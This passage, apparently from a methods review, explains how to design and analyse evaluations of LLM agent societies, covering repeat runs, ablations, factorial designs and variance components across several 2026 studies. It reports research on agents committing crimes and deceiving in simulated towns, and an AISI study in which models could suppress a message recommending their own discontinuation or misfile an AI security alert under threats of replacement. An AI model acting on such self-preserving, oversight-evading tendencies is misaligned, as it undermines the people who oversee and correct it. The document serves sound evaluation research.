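| 5 | 45% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.00001 |

A test at the usual 5% level therefore needs at least four worlds per model, and four are enough only if the two models' results don't overlap. A study that compares four models with each other makes six comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by six, giving 0.0083, so the study needs at least five worlds per model.

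Smaller differences take many more worlds to detect. If crime counts followed bell curves, you would need 6 worlds per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two standard deviations. You would need 17 for a difference of one standard deviation and 64 for half a standard deviation.

Planning this way requires an estimate of the standard deviation, and a few runs give a poor one. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes its own standard deviations from three runs as "coarse estimates". If results follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate from three runs. With ten runs, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

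### Emergence World's "several" runs

Akkil and colleagues report that the numbers varied between runs of the same configuration, but that each world's qualitative behaviour was consistent. They don't say how many runs they did, and they released logs only for the representative run of each world.

The missing number matters because, if all the Claude towns survived and all the Grok towns died out, the *p*-value would be 0.10 with three runs of each and 0.029 with four. The bound above also implies that if all *k* runs ended the same way, the probability of that ending is at least 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup> with 95% confidence. This is 37% for three runs, 55% for five and 74% for ten.

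It also matters what the team counted as consistent, because two towns could share a label such as "collapse" while differing greatly in crime. Crime counts varied widely between the three runs of the rebuilt Grok town without enforcement. If the original towns varied as much, the Grok and Gemini worlds, which had similar crime rates, could easily have had very different ones in another run.

The statement still has some value, because the difference in crime between the Claude and Gemini worlds would be hard to attribute to chance if it appeared in every repeat. A table listing survivors, crimes and votes for each run would let readers check whether it did.

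### When worlds are expensive

Few teams have the resources to run 17 full-length worlds per model. The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to run shorter worlds, since five three-day worlds take about as many calls as one 15-day world. But shorter worlds can end before slow developments appear, such as the late deception in the Claude world.

The design-effect table shows that smaller worlds give more information per agent if ρ stays about the same. But a town of five is a different society from a town of ten, with fewer possible alliances and more power for one stubborn voter. A sensible compromise is to run many small or short worlds and then check the main result in a few full-sized ones.

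Researchers can also give different models the same luck. They might use the same weather, turn order and starting positions in the first world of each model, another set in the second, and so on. Ye and colleagues paired their conditions in this way. If σ² is the variance between worlds and *r* is the correlation between paired worlds, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ²(1 − *r*)

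A correlation of 0.5 between paired worlds halves the variance of the difference between them, which helps as much as doubling the number of worlds. To keep the correlation high, the software should attach each random draw to a particular event, such as the weather on day three. If it takes draws from a single stream, one extra action in one world will shift all the later draws. In very small studies, though, pairing can make statistical significance harder to reach. The exact test for paired worlds only swaps the models within each pair, so its smallest two-sided *p*-value is 2/2<sup>*k*</sup> for *k* pairs, and it takes six pairs to get below 0.05.

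Researchers can also avoid rerunning a world from the start by storing its full state and starting several continuations from it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records every reply from the model and the tools, so that a run can replay its past exactly and then branch off. Alisch and colleagues restarted one of their worlds from its saved end state, both with changes to certain agents and as an unchanged control. Without the control, they couldn't have separated the effect of a change from ordinary variation between continuations.

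Branches share a past, so they aren't independent worlds. If half of the variance in crime comes from events before the branching point, the correlation between branches is ρ = 0.5, and ten branches from one saved state give only as much information as about 1.8 separate worlds. Branching several different worlds a few times each is better than branching one world many times.

A study should report every run, including any that crashed or that the team stopped early. Choosing one run after seeing them all can mislead even when the choice is honest, because no single run is representative if half the towns die out and half thrive. A less careful choice can make identical models look different. If two identical models get five runs each and the results are normally distributed, the highest run of one will exceed the lowest run of the other by 2.3 standard deviations on average. A team that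 wants to describe one world in detail can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how to choose it (for example, by taking the run with the median number of crimes) and reporting the results of the other runs beside it.

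## Changing the setup: ablations and factorial designs

Rerunning a simulated town shows how much its outcome varies by chance. But every run has the same roles, tools and rules, so even a hundred matching results can't show whether the agents would behave the same way in a different town. To find out, a researcher has to change the setup and run the simulation again. Akkil and colleagues changed only the model, so their study can't separate what the models tend to do in general from how they respond to one particular town.

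### Removing parts of the setup

These ablations suit a town like Emergence World:

| Change | If crime falls sharply | If crime stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral roles: job titles without characters or aims | The agents were largely playing their characters | The behaviour doesn't need the role text |
| No invitation: the criminal tools stay, but nothing suggests using them | The agents were acting on the suggestion | The tendency is more likely to belong to the model |
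| Reworded tools: the same functions in plain language | Dramatic wording prompted the crimes | The agents respond to what the tools do |
| No memory | Crime depends on the past, for example through grudges or copying | The agents respond to what is in front of them |
| No scarcity: enough free energy that no agent can die | Crime was mainly a means of survival | Need isn't the main motive |
| Hidden model names | The agents may have been acting out a product's reputation | The name matters little |

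A researcher comparing two models should check whether the gap between them changes, because crime can fall by the same amount in both towns.

An ablation should remove the encouragement to commit crimes but keep the opportunity. Agents without a punching tool can't punch, so their town would be peaceful whatever they were like. An ablation can also change more than the researcher intended. For example, agents without memory may forget to recharge and die early, which leaves fewer agents to commit crimes. A fall in total crime is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of crimes per action falls too.

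Some parts of a setup also shape others. Alisch and colleagues took twenty pairs of agents and gave one agent in each pair either the other's memory or the other's persona. Either change moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. The two effects can't simply add up, because swapping both would then move the recipient about 120% of the way. A likely reason is that an agent's memories already reflect the persona it had when it wrote them. Deleting the role text halfway through a run may therefore leave much of the role's influence in place, so a test of neutral roles should use them from the first day, with empty memories.

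One agent's role may matter more than all the others. In a study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes. They describe that agent as instigated by its prompt.

### Random and scripted agents

An agent that picks its actions at random has no preference for or against crime, so its crime rate shows how much crime the list of tools produces without any intent. If an agent chose evenly among Emergence World's roughly 120 tools, three of which are criminal, 2.5% of its actions would be crimes, or 3.3% if intimidation counts as a crime. The true baseline could be higher or lower because not every tool is usable at every moment.

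The crime rates in the Grok and Gemini worlds, 4.6% and 5.3%, are not far above this rough figure, so it is unclear whether those agents sought out crime or mostly failed to avoid it. The Claude agents are a clearer case. Their risk researcher alone took 1,826 actions and committed no crimes, whereas a random agent would have committed about 50.

The crime rate under random choice is an arbitrary baseline because it depends on which tools the designers include. Adding sixty harmless tools would lower it by a third without making the town any safer. An agent that follows a simple script can be a more useful comparison.

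*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which five agents share an orchard. Apples grow back only while others remain nearby, so agents that eat everything at once destroy their own food supply. A team of scripted agents eats apples as soon as it can. Teams running on each of eight language models earned more than the scripted team, but the margin was clear only for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and every team eventually stripped the orchard. The other six models' earnings are therefore weak evidence that their agents planned ahead. Guo and colleagues hid new rules in each episode, drawn from about 60 million possible sets, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answers in advance. But they ran only three episodes per model, so they sampled very few of those sets.

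Scripts can also represent the dispositions that a researcher wants to tell apart. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) ran both rule-based and language-model agents through the same range of settings in a sustainability game. Within a run, every rule-based agent had the same fixed preferences for producing and attacking, so each run showed how one known disposition affects a group. Researchers can use runs like these to estimate the probabilities in a likelihood ratio. The scripts can only approximate a language model's dispositions, because the model has no explicit preference settings to copy.

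### Why one change at a time can fail

The obvious way to run ablations is to start from one setup, change one thing, restore it and change the next. This can miss the most important result. The following violation rates are invented:

| | Prompt licenses violence | Prompt doesn't license violence |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 0.6% |
| Model B | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Suppose a town with model B and no licence in the prompt has a rate of 0.4%. Switching to model A raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points, and adding the licence to model B's prompt raises it by 0.1. A researcher would expect both changes together to give 0.7%, and might not run the town that combines them, where the actual rate is 5%.

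Most of the crime in the violent town requires both the original model and the licence in the prompt. To a researcher who starts from that town and changes one factor at a time, each seems to be responsible for nearly all the crime, because switching to model B removes 4.5 of the 5 points and deleting the licence removes 4.4. Since most of the crime needs both, it makes no sense to ask which of them caused the larger share.

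The size of the interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

(5 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.4) = 4.3 percentage points

The gap between the models is 4.5 points with the licence and 0.2 points without it. The 4.3-point difference comes from model A responding more strongly to the licence.

### Personas and payoffs in a climate game

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) contains a real case of this pattern. Four agents, playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each chose once between a green action and a selfish one, without seeing the others' choices. The researchers recorded how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action.

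The experiment crossed two factors. Agents either had a persona (a short description of their character's motives) or didn't, and they either saw a table of payoffs or had to infer the incentives from a story. Each of four models played 53 scenarios five times under each of the four combinations. The equilibrium was for everyone to act green in 41 "green" scenarios, such as one with a heavy carbon tax, and for everyone to act selfishly in the other 12, the "tragedy" scenarios.

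| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs visible | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy: Qwen-32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Tragedy: Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% | 65% |
| Tragedy: Llama-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tragedy: Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Green: Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Green: Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
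| Green: Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Green: Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

For Qwen-32B in the tragedy scenarios, removing the persona or showing the payoffs alone changed nothing, but doing both raised the equilibrium rate from 0% to 90%. Researchers who started with personas and hidden payoffs and changed one thing at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. The same two changes left Llama-8B at 0%, so the interaction also depends on the model.

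Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override incentives, but their ablation removed the persona and also added an instruction to choose "based on the payoff information provided". Agents with hidden payoffs had no such information to use, so this instruction could have produced much of the jump by itself. One of the study's seven alternative persona prompts tells agents to maximise their payoffs, and comparing its results with the no-persona results would help separate the two explanations.

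The green scenarios also suggest that Qwen-32B does not simply follow payoffs once its persona is removed. An agent that followed payoffs would act green there, but the equilibrium rate fell to 16.6%. The model may have misread the payoff table, which covers 16 combinations of choices, or tended towards selfish actions in general.

The paper is also unclear about which equilibrium the agents reached. The main text describes the 90% as tragedy outcomes, but an appendix table lists 54 equilibria in that condition and classes none of them as tragedy or green. The interaction in the equilibrium rate is therefore the safer finding.

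### Survival pressure in the Energy Society

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) manipulated survival pressure in a society that lasted up to 30 rounds. Five agents, each running on a different small model, earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every token they generated. An agent with no energy left shut down until another agent donated some. The energy cost of a call was

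C = 0.015 × T × S<sup>α</sup>

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. With α at its normal value of 0.5, larger models paid more per token.

Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. They ran both goals in the basic setup and in five variants that each changed one thing, with five runs of each combination. The goal is therefore fully crossed with the other changes, but those changes are never combined with each other.

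In the basic setup, agents with the selfish goal never donated. With the shared goal, donations made up 29% of the Gemma agent's actions. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy, and the donors sometimes ran out themselves as a result. When the researchers removed survival pressure by setting α to zero, no agent shut down or donated, whichever goal it had. Donations therefore needed both the shared goal and an agent at risk. If the researchers had tested only the setup without survival pressure, they would have found that the shared goal had no effect on generosity.

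This variant sets α to zero to remove the penalty for size, but that also lowers the charge per token for every model, which removes most of the survival pressure. At the normal setting, a model of size 4 is charged twice the basic rate per token and a model of size 9 is charged three times. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers could have charged every model about 2.4 times the basic rate, the average multiplier in the original setup.

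Removing the discussion phase had a similar side effect. It saved tokens, so agents survived longer and had more chances to choose the same job as another agent. Agents with the selfish goal did this 21.0 times per run, up from 12.8. The increase suggests that they had used discussion to coordinate, but longer survival could also explain some of it.

Removing memory raised the share of hard questions that agents attempted from 38% to 57% with the selfish goal and from 36% to 58% with the shared one. Agents with memory had probably learned which questions they tended to get wrong. The effect was about the same size under both goals, so there is little sign of an interaction between memory and goal.

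Halving the number of jobs from 12 to 6 didn't cause a collapse, which isn't surprising, since there was still at least one job for each of the five agents. In another variant, agents could spend 10 energy to make a job worthless, and only one agent did, four times. Sabotage took more than the seemingly small 10 energy, because it also used up the agent's turn and with it a chance to earn.

### Full and fractional factorial designs

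A full factorial design runs every combination of the factors, so it can find interactions. It also uses every world to estimate each factor's average effect. With 16 worlds and three on/off factors, it runs each of the eight combinations twice, so every factor is on in eight worlds and off in the other eight. A one-at-a-time study would divide the same 16 worlds among four setups and estimate each effect by comparing four worlds with four. It would need 32 worlds to be as precise.

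An interaction is a difference between two gaps, and its standard error is twice that of an average effect estimated from the same worlds. Detecting an interaction as large as an average effect therefore takes four times as many worlds.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. The choice between two models is one two-level factor, and the six ablations in the first table add six more, which makes 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations. A fractional factorial design runs a carefully chosen subset of them, but it can't distinguish certain effects from one another.

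The invented violation rates show what can go wrong. Suppose a researcher adds memory as a third factor, that memory in fact has no effect, and that the researcher runs only half of the eight combinations:

| Model | Licence | Memory | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 5% |
| A | No | No | 0.6% |
| B | Yes | No | 0.5% |
| B | No | Yes | 0.4% |

Each model, prompt and memory setting appears in two of the four worlds, but comparing these worlds can't separate the effect of memory from the interaction between model and licence. The average crime rate is 2.7% with memory and 0.55% without, and the whole difference comes from that interaction, not from memory.

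Larger fractions avoid the worst of these mix-ups. For seven two-level factors, the options are:

| Worlds | What the design can separate |
|---|---|
| 8 | Average effects, but only if no two factors interact |
| 16 | Average effects from two-factor interactions, but not those interactions from one another |
| 32 | Also the interaction of the model with each of the other six factors, if the researcher chooses the fraction for this purpose |
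| 64 | All average effects and all two-factor interactions |
| 128 | Everything, including interactions among three or more factors |

These descriptions assume that interactions among three or more factors are negligible, except in the last row. 32 worlds are a good compromise for studying a model's dispositions, because interactions that involve the model matter most. The table covers only which effects a design can separate, and noisy outcomes may require several worlds per combination of factor settings.

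### Twelve factors and 628,653 samples

When factors have many levels, researchers can draw a value for each factor at random for every run. AISI used this approach in April 2026 in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models in 11 environments, as single agents rather than societies. In one environment, an assistant sorted messages for a chief executive and could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. In another, an assistant filtered spam and could misfile a security alert about an AI. A language model judged whether each response was "unsanctioned", meaning that the tested model had acted on its own in a way that violated norms or human intentions.

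The researchers called a factor strategic if it affects whether an unsanctioned act would make sense for an agent pursuing a goal.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal in the system prompt | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| A conflict between the AI's goal and the humans' | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
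| Human review of its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the act would achieve its purpose | The date |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

Each factor had between two and eight values, so an environment that includes all twelve factors has about 7.4 million combinations. Random draws covered only a small part of these but kept the factors independent, so the researchers could estimate each factor's average effect.

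They used a logistic model:

P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting level for one model in one environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current value. The odds of an event, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, equal exp(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂). A given change in one factor therefore multiplies the odds by the same number, called the odds ratio, whatever the values of the other factors.

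An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double. For rare behaviour, this is nearly the same as doubling the rate, for example from 1% to 2%. Doubling the odds also raises a rate from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but their odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2.

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. If a licence for violence raises one model's rate from 1% to 2% and another's from 10% to 18%, the increases are 1 and 8 percentage points, but the licence roughly doubles the odds for both models. In the invented example above, the odds ratio between models A and B is about 10.5 with the licence and 1.5 without, so model and licence interact on either scale.

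### Why the study measured changes in rates

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that the rate of a behaviour in one setup can be explained in too many ways. A model that resists being shut down may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may resist only because researchers searched for a scenario that would make it do so. Researchers usually do search this way, and a determined search might get a model to do almost anything. Varying the threat helps to separate these explanations, because a tendency towards self-preservation should make the model interfere more when it is under threat.

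A low rate can be ambiguous too. A model may rarely interfere with its shutdown because it has little tendency to preserve itself, or because it avoids interfering with any process that people have set up. The two kinds of model would behave differently if the threat didn't look like a shutdown.

The raw counts support this caution. All 678 of GPT-5's unsanctioned responses came from one environment, where it could fail to flag an incorrect automated decision in a review. The researchers note that some of these cases may reflect confusion about the task.

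### What affected behaviour

Strategic and non-strategic factors had roughly equal explanatory power. To compare them, the researchers fitted the logistic model with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all twelve and none. If A, B, C and D are the log-likelihoods of these four fits (a measure of how well each predicts the data), the strategic share is

[(A − D) + (C − B)] / [2(C − D)]

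This measure averages the improvement from adding the strategic factors first and the improvement from adding them last, then expresses that average as a share of the total improvement. The share was slightly over half across the 17 models with enough data, and between 30% and 70% for most of them. It depends on which factors were on the list and how forcefully the scenarios presented them, so a blunter threat could have changed it. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear what to infer from the figure.

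The largest individual effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence. Whether the act would achieve its purpose had little effect, which is some evidence that the models weren't carefully weighing consequences. However, the scenarios' cues about whether the act would succeed were often subtler than their cues about threats.

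More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this trend came from one environment. In it, a user asked the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and the judge counted not sending it as unsanctioned behavior. Claude models often asked the user to confirm first, which could be sensible. When the researchers left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

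The researchers tested only a few interactions between factors, found none significant and expected any others to be small. The climate game is a reason to doubt this expectation, and the study's own data also hint that interactions may matter more. In a handful of cases, the researchers ran the same combinations 30 times, which let them estimate how well a perfect predictor could do. An expanded version of their model, which still only added up the factors' effects, achieved about half of that on average. Interactions could account for some of the rest.

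Some effects clearly depended on the model. Adding irrelevant material to the scenario increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's. A ranking of these companies' models could therefore change with the length of the prompt.

The logistic model also suits agent societies, provided that the researcher adds a term for each world or uses one result per world.

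### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they rewrote the scenarios until some appeared. This is a reasonable way to show that a behaviour is possible, but it can bias a later ablation. Suppose a team starts with a scenario that threatens the model, adjusts it until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat never mattered, because the team fitted every detail to the version with the threat. The researchers call this circular analysis.

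The bias can be large. Suppose a designer writes 20 versions of a town with scarce energy, keeps the one with the most crime and then makes energy plentiful in it. Suppose also that scarcity has no effect on average, and that each version's crime levels with scarce and plentiful energy are independent draws from the same bell curve. The chosen town's crime level will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average when energy is scarce, but only average when it is plentiful. Running the chosen town many times won't remove this false effect if the crime comes from a quirk in the wording of its description.

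To avoid tuning the scenarios to the version with a threat, the AISI team drew the combination of factors at random each time they tested a rewrite. They also drew the model at random, so that the scenarios wouldn't suit one model in particular. This protection is only partial, because the draws favoured combinations that the team expected to cause trouble. Goal conflict, for example, was present 75% of the time. The team also selected the final scenarios because they produced misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

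Agent societies carry the same risk. Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted their rebuilt town until its Grok agents behaved like the originals. If someone ran another model in that town and found less crime, the tuning could explain part of the difference. It would be fairer to develop a town on a random mix of models and settings, then fix its design before starting the comparison.

### Does removing the incentive remove the test?

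One objection to these ablations is that they remove the temptation a researcher may want to study. A town with plentiful energy, neutral roles and no mention of violence may be peaceful whichever model runs the agents, just as almost anyone can be honest when there is nothing to gain from lying. A peaceful result in such a town therefore doesn't show how the model would behave under pressure.

But it's a reason to keep the original town in the study alongside the others. The researcher can report each model's behaviour at several levels of temptation. For violence, the prompt could describe the tool plainly at the first level, name violence as a way to meet a need at the second, and encourage it in an agent's role at the third. AISI's instructions about misaligned behaviour had five such levels, from encouraging the model to ignore common expectations to forbidding a list of specific acts.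 Intermediate levels can also show where a behaviour begins. The Energy Society had only two token-price settings, so it can't show how much survival pressure makes agents start to donate.

A single average over the levels would hide how much the difference between the models depends on the licence. In the invented example, model A is ten times as violent as model B with the licence and only one and a half times as violent without it. The averages are 2.8% for A and 0.45% for B, a ratio of about six, which matches neither condition. They also depend on the proportion of towns run with the licence, and there is no neutral way to choose that proportion. A company that plans to give its agents aggressive instructions should look at the comparison with the licence, and other companies should look at the one without it.

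## Splitting the variance between model, setup and chance

Suppose a researcher runs several models in several towns, repeating each combination. The outcomes will vary partly because of the models, partly because of the towns and partly by chance. Methods from educational and psychological testing can estimate how much each source contributes and how well a ranking of the models would hold up in new towns.

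### Four sources of variation

When every model runs in every setup, the outcome of one world is a sum:

Y = μ + model + setup + model×setup + seed

Here μ is the average over all worlds. The model term is a model's average minus μ, and the setup term is a setup's average minus μ. Adding both terms to μ gives a predicted average for each pair of model and setup. The interaction term, model×setup, is the pair's actual average minus that prediction, and the seed term is a single run's outcome minus its pair's average.

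In this invented study, three models each run twice in two towns, and the entries are crimes per 100 actions:

| Model | Town 1 | Town 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 10 | 4, 6 | 7 |
| B | 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Model A is 2 above the overall average of 5 and town 1 is 1 above it, so the predicted average for the pair is 8 crimes. The pair's actual average is 9, so the interaction term is 1. The first run was 1 below the pair's average, so its result is 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 8.

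To measure the spread, the researcher squares each term and adds the squares over all 12 worlds. This gives 32 for the model, 12 for the setup, 8 for the interaction and 12 for the seed. These add up to 64, the sum of the squared distances of the 12 results from their mean of 5. The model's share, which statisticians call η² (eta squared), is 32/64, or 50%.

This share is too high, because luck also moves averages. Three identical models would still get slightly different averages, and η² would credit those differences to the model. Analysis of variance corrects for this with mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences that went into it. If the models and towns are random samples from larger populations, each mean square estimates a known mixture of variance components. With n<sub>m</sub> models, n<sub>s</sub> setups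 and n<sub>k</sub> runs per pair, the mixtures are:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 | 2 | 16 | σ²<sub>e</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>σ²<sub>ms</sub> + n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>k</sub>σ²<sub>m</sub> | σ²<sub>m</sub> = 3 |
| Setup | 12 | 1 | 12 | σ²<sub>e</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>σ²<sub>ms</sub> + n<sub>m</sub>n<sub>k</sub>σ²<sub>s</sub> | σ²<sub>s</sub> = 1.3 |
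| Model×setup | 8 | 2 | 4 | σ²<sub>e</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>σ²<sub>ms</sub> | σ²<sub>ms</sub> = 1 |
| Seed | 12 | 6 | 2 | σ²<sub>e</sub> | σ²<sub>e</sub> = 2 |

Researchers calculate the components from the bottom row up. The seed component is 2. Subtracting it from the interaction's mean square and dividing by the two runs gives an interaction component of (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The model component is (16 − 4)/(2 × 2) = 3. The model now accounts for 41% of the total instead of 50%. An estimate can also be negative, and researchers then usually set it to zero, meaning that they couldn't distinguish that component from noise in the study.

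Emergence World has four single-model worlds, each with one published run of one setup. The differences between them combine variance from the model (σ²<sub>m</sub>), from its interaction with the town (σ²<sub>ms</sub>) and from chance (σ²<sub>e</sub>), and no calculation can separate the three from these runs alone. Figures from the unpublished repeat runs would let a reader estimate the variance from chance. Separating the model's effect from its interaction with the town would take runs in a second town.

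### How many setups does a ranking need?

Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats a score as a sample from all the scores a researcher could have obtained under equally acceptable conditions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial with simulated data, divides the work into two steps. A "G-study" estimates the variance components, and a "D-study" uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. For ranking models, the measure of reliability is the generalisability coefficient:

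G = σ²<sub>m</sub> / (σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>ms</sub>/n<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(n<sub>s</sub>n<sub>k</sub>))

G, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. G leaves out the setup component because a violent town that adds the same number of crimes to every model's total doesn't change their ranking.

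Suppose that σ²<sub>m</sub> = 4, σ²<sub>ms</sub> = 6 and σ²<sub>e</sub> = 10. With one setup and five runs,

G = 4 / (4 + 6/1 + 10/5) = 4/12 = 0.33

| Setups | Runs per setup | Worlds per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.40 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.88 |

Increasing the number of runs of the same town from 5 to 50 raises G only from 0.33 to 0.39, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.40. More runs shrink the seed term but not the interaction term, which shrinks only when the researcher adds setups. Six setups with five runs each raise G to 0.75 with only 30 worlds per model.

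G also has a more concrete meaning. If all the terms follow bell curves, the probability that a study puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(√G)/π

with the angle in radians. This gives 70% for a G of 0.33 and 83% for a G of 0.75, compared with 50% for guessing.

A reasonable compromise is two or three runs in each of as many setups as the team can write. Thirty setups with one run each look best of all, but someone has to write 30 towns, and with one run per model in each setup, the researcher can't tell the interaction between model and setup from chance.

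A claim about an absolute level, such as that a model commits more than five crimes per 100 actions, needs a stricter measure because the towns in the study may have happened to be violent ones. Kishore's dependability coefficient allows for this by adding σ²<sub>s</sub>/n<sub>s</sub> to the denominator. In the invented study of three models, G is 0.75 and the dependability coefficient is 0.64.

### One town or many?

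A company that plans to use its agents in one particular town has no need to generalise to others. If model A does unusually well there, the company benefits whether or not A would do well elsewhere. The interaction then counts as part of what the company wants to know, and it moves into the numerator:

(σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>ms</sub>) / (σ²<sub>m</sub> + σ²<sub>ms</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/n<sub>k</sub>)

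With the same components as before, five runs of one town give a G of 10/12, or 0.83, and 50 runs give 0.98. So the company could rank these models in its own town almost perfectly with 50 runs, but the same runs give a G of 0.39 for a claim about the models in general. The second and third claims on the ladder, "this setup with this model tends to go this way" and "this model tends to act this way across setups", can therefore differ greatly in reliability even with the same data.

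*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks, which test skills such as programming, web browsing and customer service. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while those for rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

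The nine benchmarks that made up most of the data used only two or three scaffolds each. Hardy and colleagues calculated that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped more, raising the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of task.

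### Three studies of simulated societies

Few researchers have split the variance for agent societies. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. They had groups of agents fish from a shared lake. The fish stock regrew between rounds, but a group that caught too many fish destroyed its food supply, and one that caught too few could starve. The agents weren't told how their catches would affect the stock. They could punish each other, learn from more successful neighbours and vote on a rule for everyone.

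The team tested seven models, each in groups that began with altruistic, selfish or mixed beliefs. They ran every combination ten times in a rich environment, where fish regrew quickly, and ten times in a harsh one. They measured how many rounds each society lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50.

| Source | Rich environment | Harsh environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 28% | 6% |
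| Starting beliefs | 2% | 2% |
| Model × starting beliefs | 4% | 11% |
| Differences between runs | 66% | 81% |

In both environments, most of the variance is between runs of the same model with the same starting beliefs, so a judgment of a model based on only one of these societies would mostly reflect chance.

The model's share of the variance is also nearly five times as large in the rich environment as in the harsh one. In the rich environment, societies of DeepSeek-R1 agents often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than those of every other model. In the harsh environment, where fish were scarce, only Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o differed significantly from each other. Societies of smaller models collapsed early there whatever their starting beliefs, while those of larger models lasted longer if they began as altruists.

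Gupta and colleagues don't report G, but we can calculate it from their test statistics if we treat the three sets of starting beliefs as a sample of setups. For a study's own design, G equals 1 minus the ratio of the interaction's mean square to the model's. It is 0.93 in the rich environment and only about 0.05 in the harsh one. The model effect was also statistically significant in the harsh environment (*p* = 0.031), but that test covers only average differences between models over these three sets of beliefs, while G estimates how well the models' ranking would hold up with other sets. Both values of G are rough because they are based on only three sets of beliefs.

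In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussion in 595 social networks of between 64 and 4,096 agents. For each network they drew seven settings at random, including the model, the number of agents and the pattern of who followed whom. The choice of model had a larger effect than any other setting, but how large depended on the outcome. It explained 27% of the variance in how easily a classifier could tell the agents' posts from human ones, and 9% of the variance in how far the agents moved towards or away from consensus. All four models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the team had trained them further on social media posts.

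*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) covers societies that mix models. In an analysis of how much the agents commented, an agent's own model explained 10% of the variance when two models shared a simulation, 16% with three and 32% with four. Most of this rise comes from the design rather than from models mattering more in more diverse groups. In the two-model simulations, an agent's partner could run on various models, and that also affected how much the agent commented. In the four-model simulations, the same four models were always present, so this source of variation disappeared. An agent's own model and its partners' models together explained a similar share of the variance with two, three and four models (28%, 27% and 32%).

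### Models and scaffolds in single agents

Studies of agents that work alone usually attribute a larger share of the variance to the model. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the particular pairing of the two for 9%.

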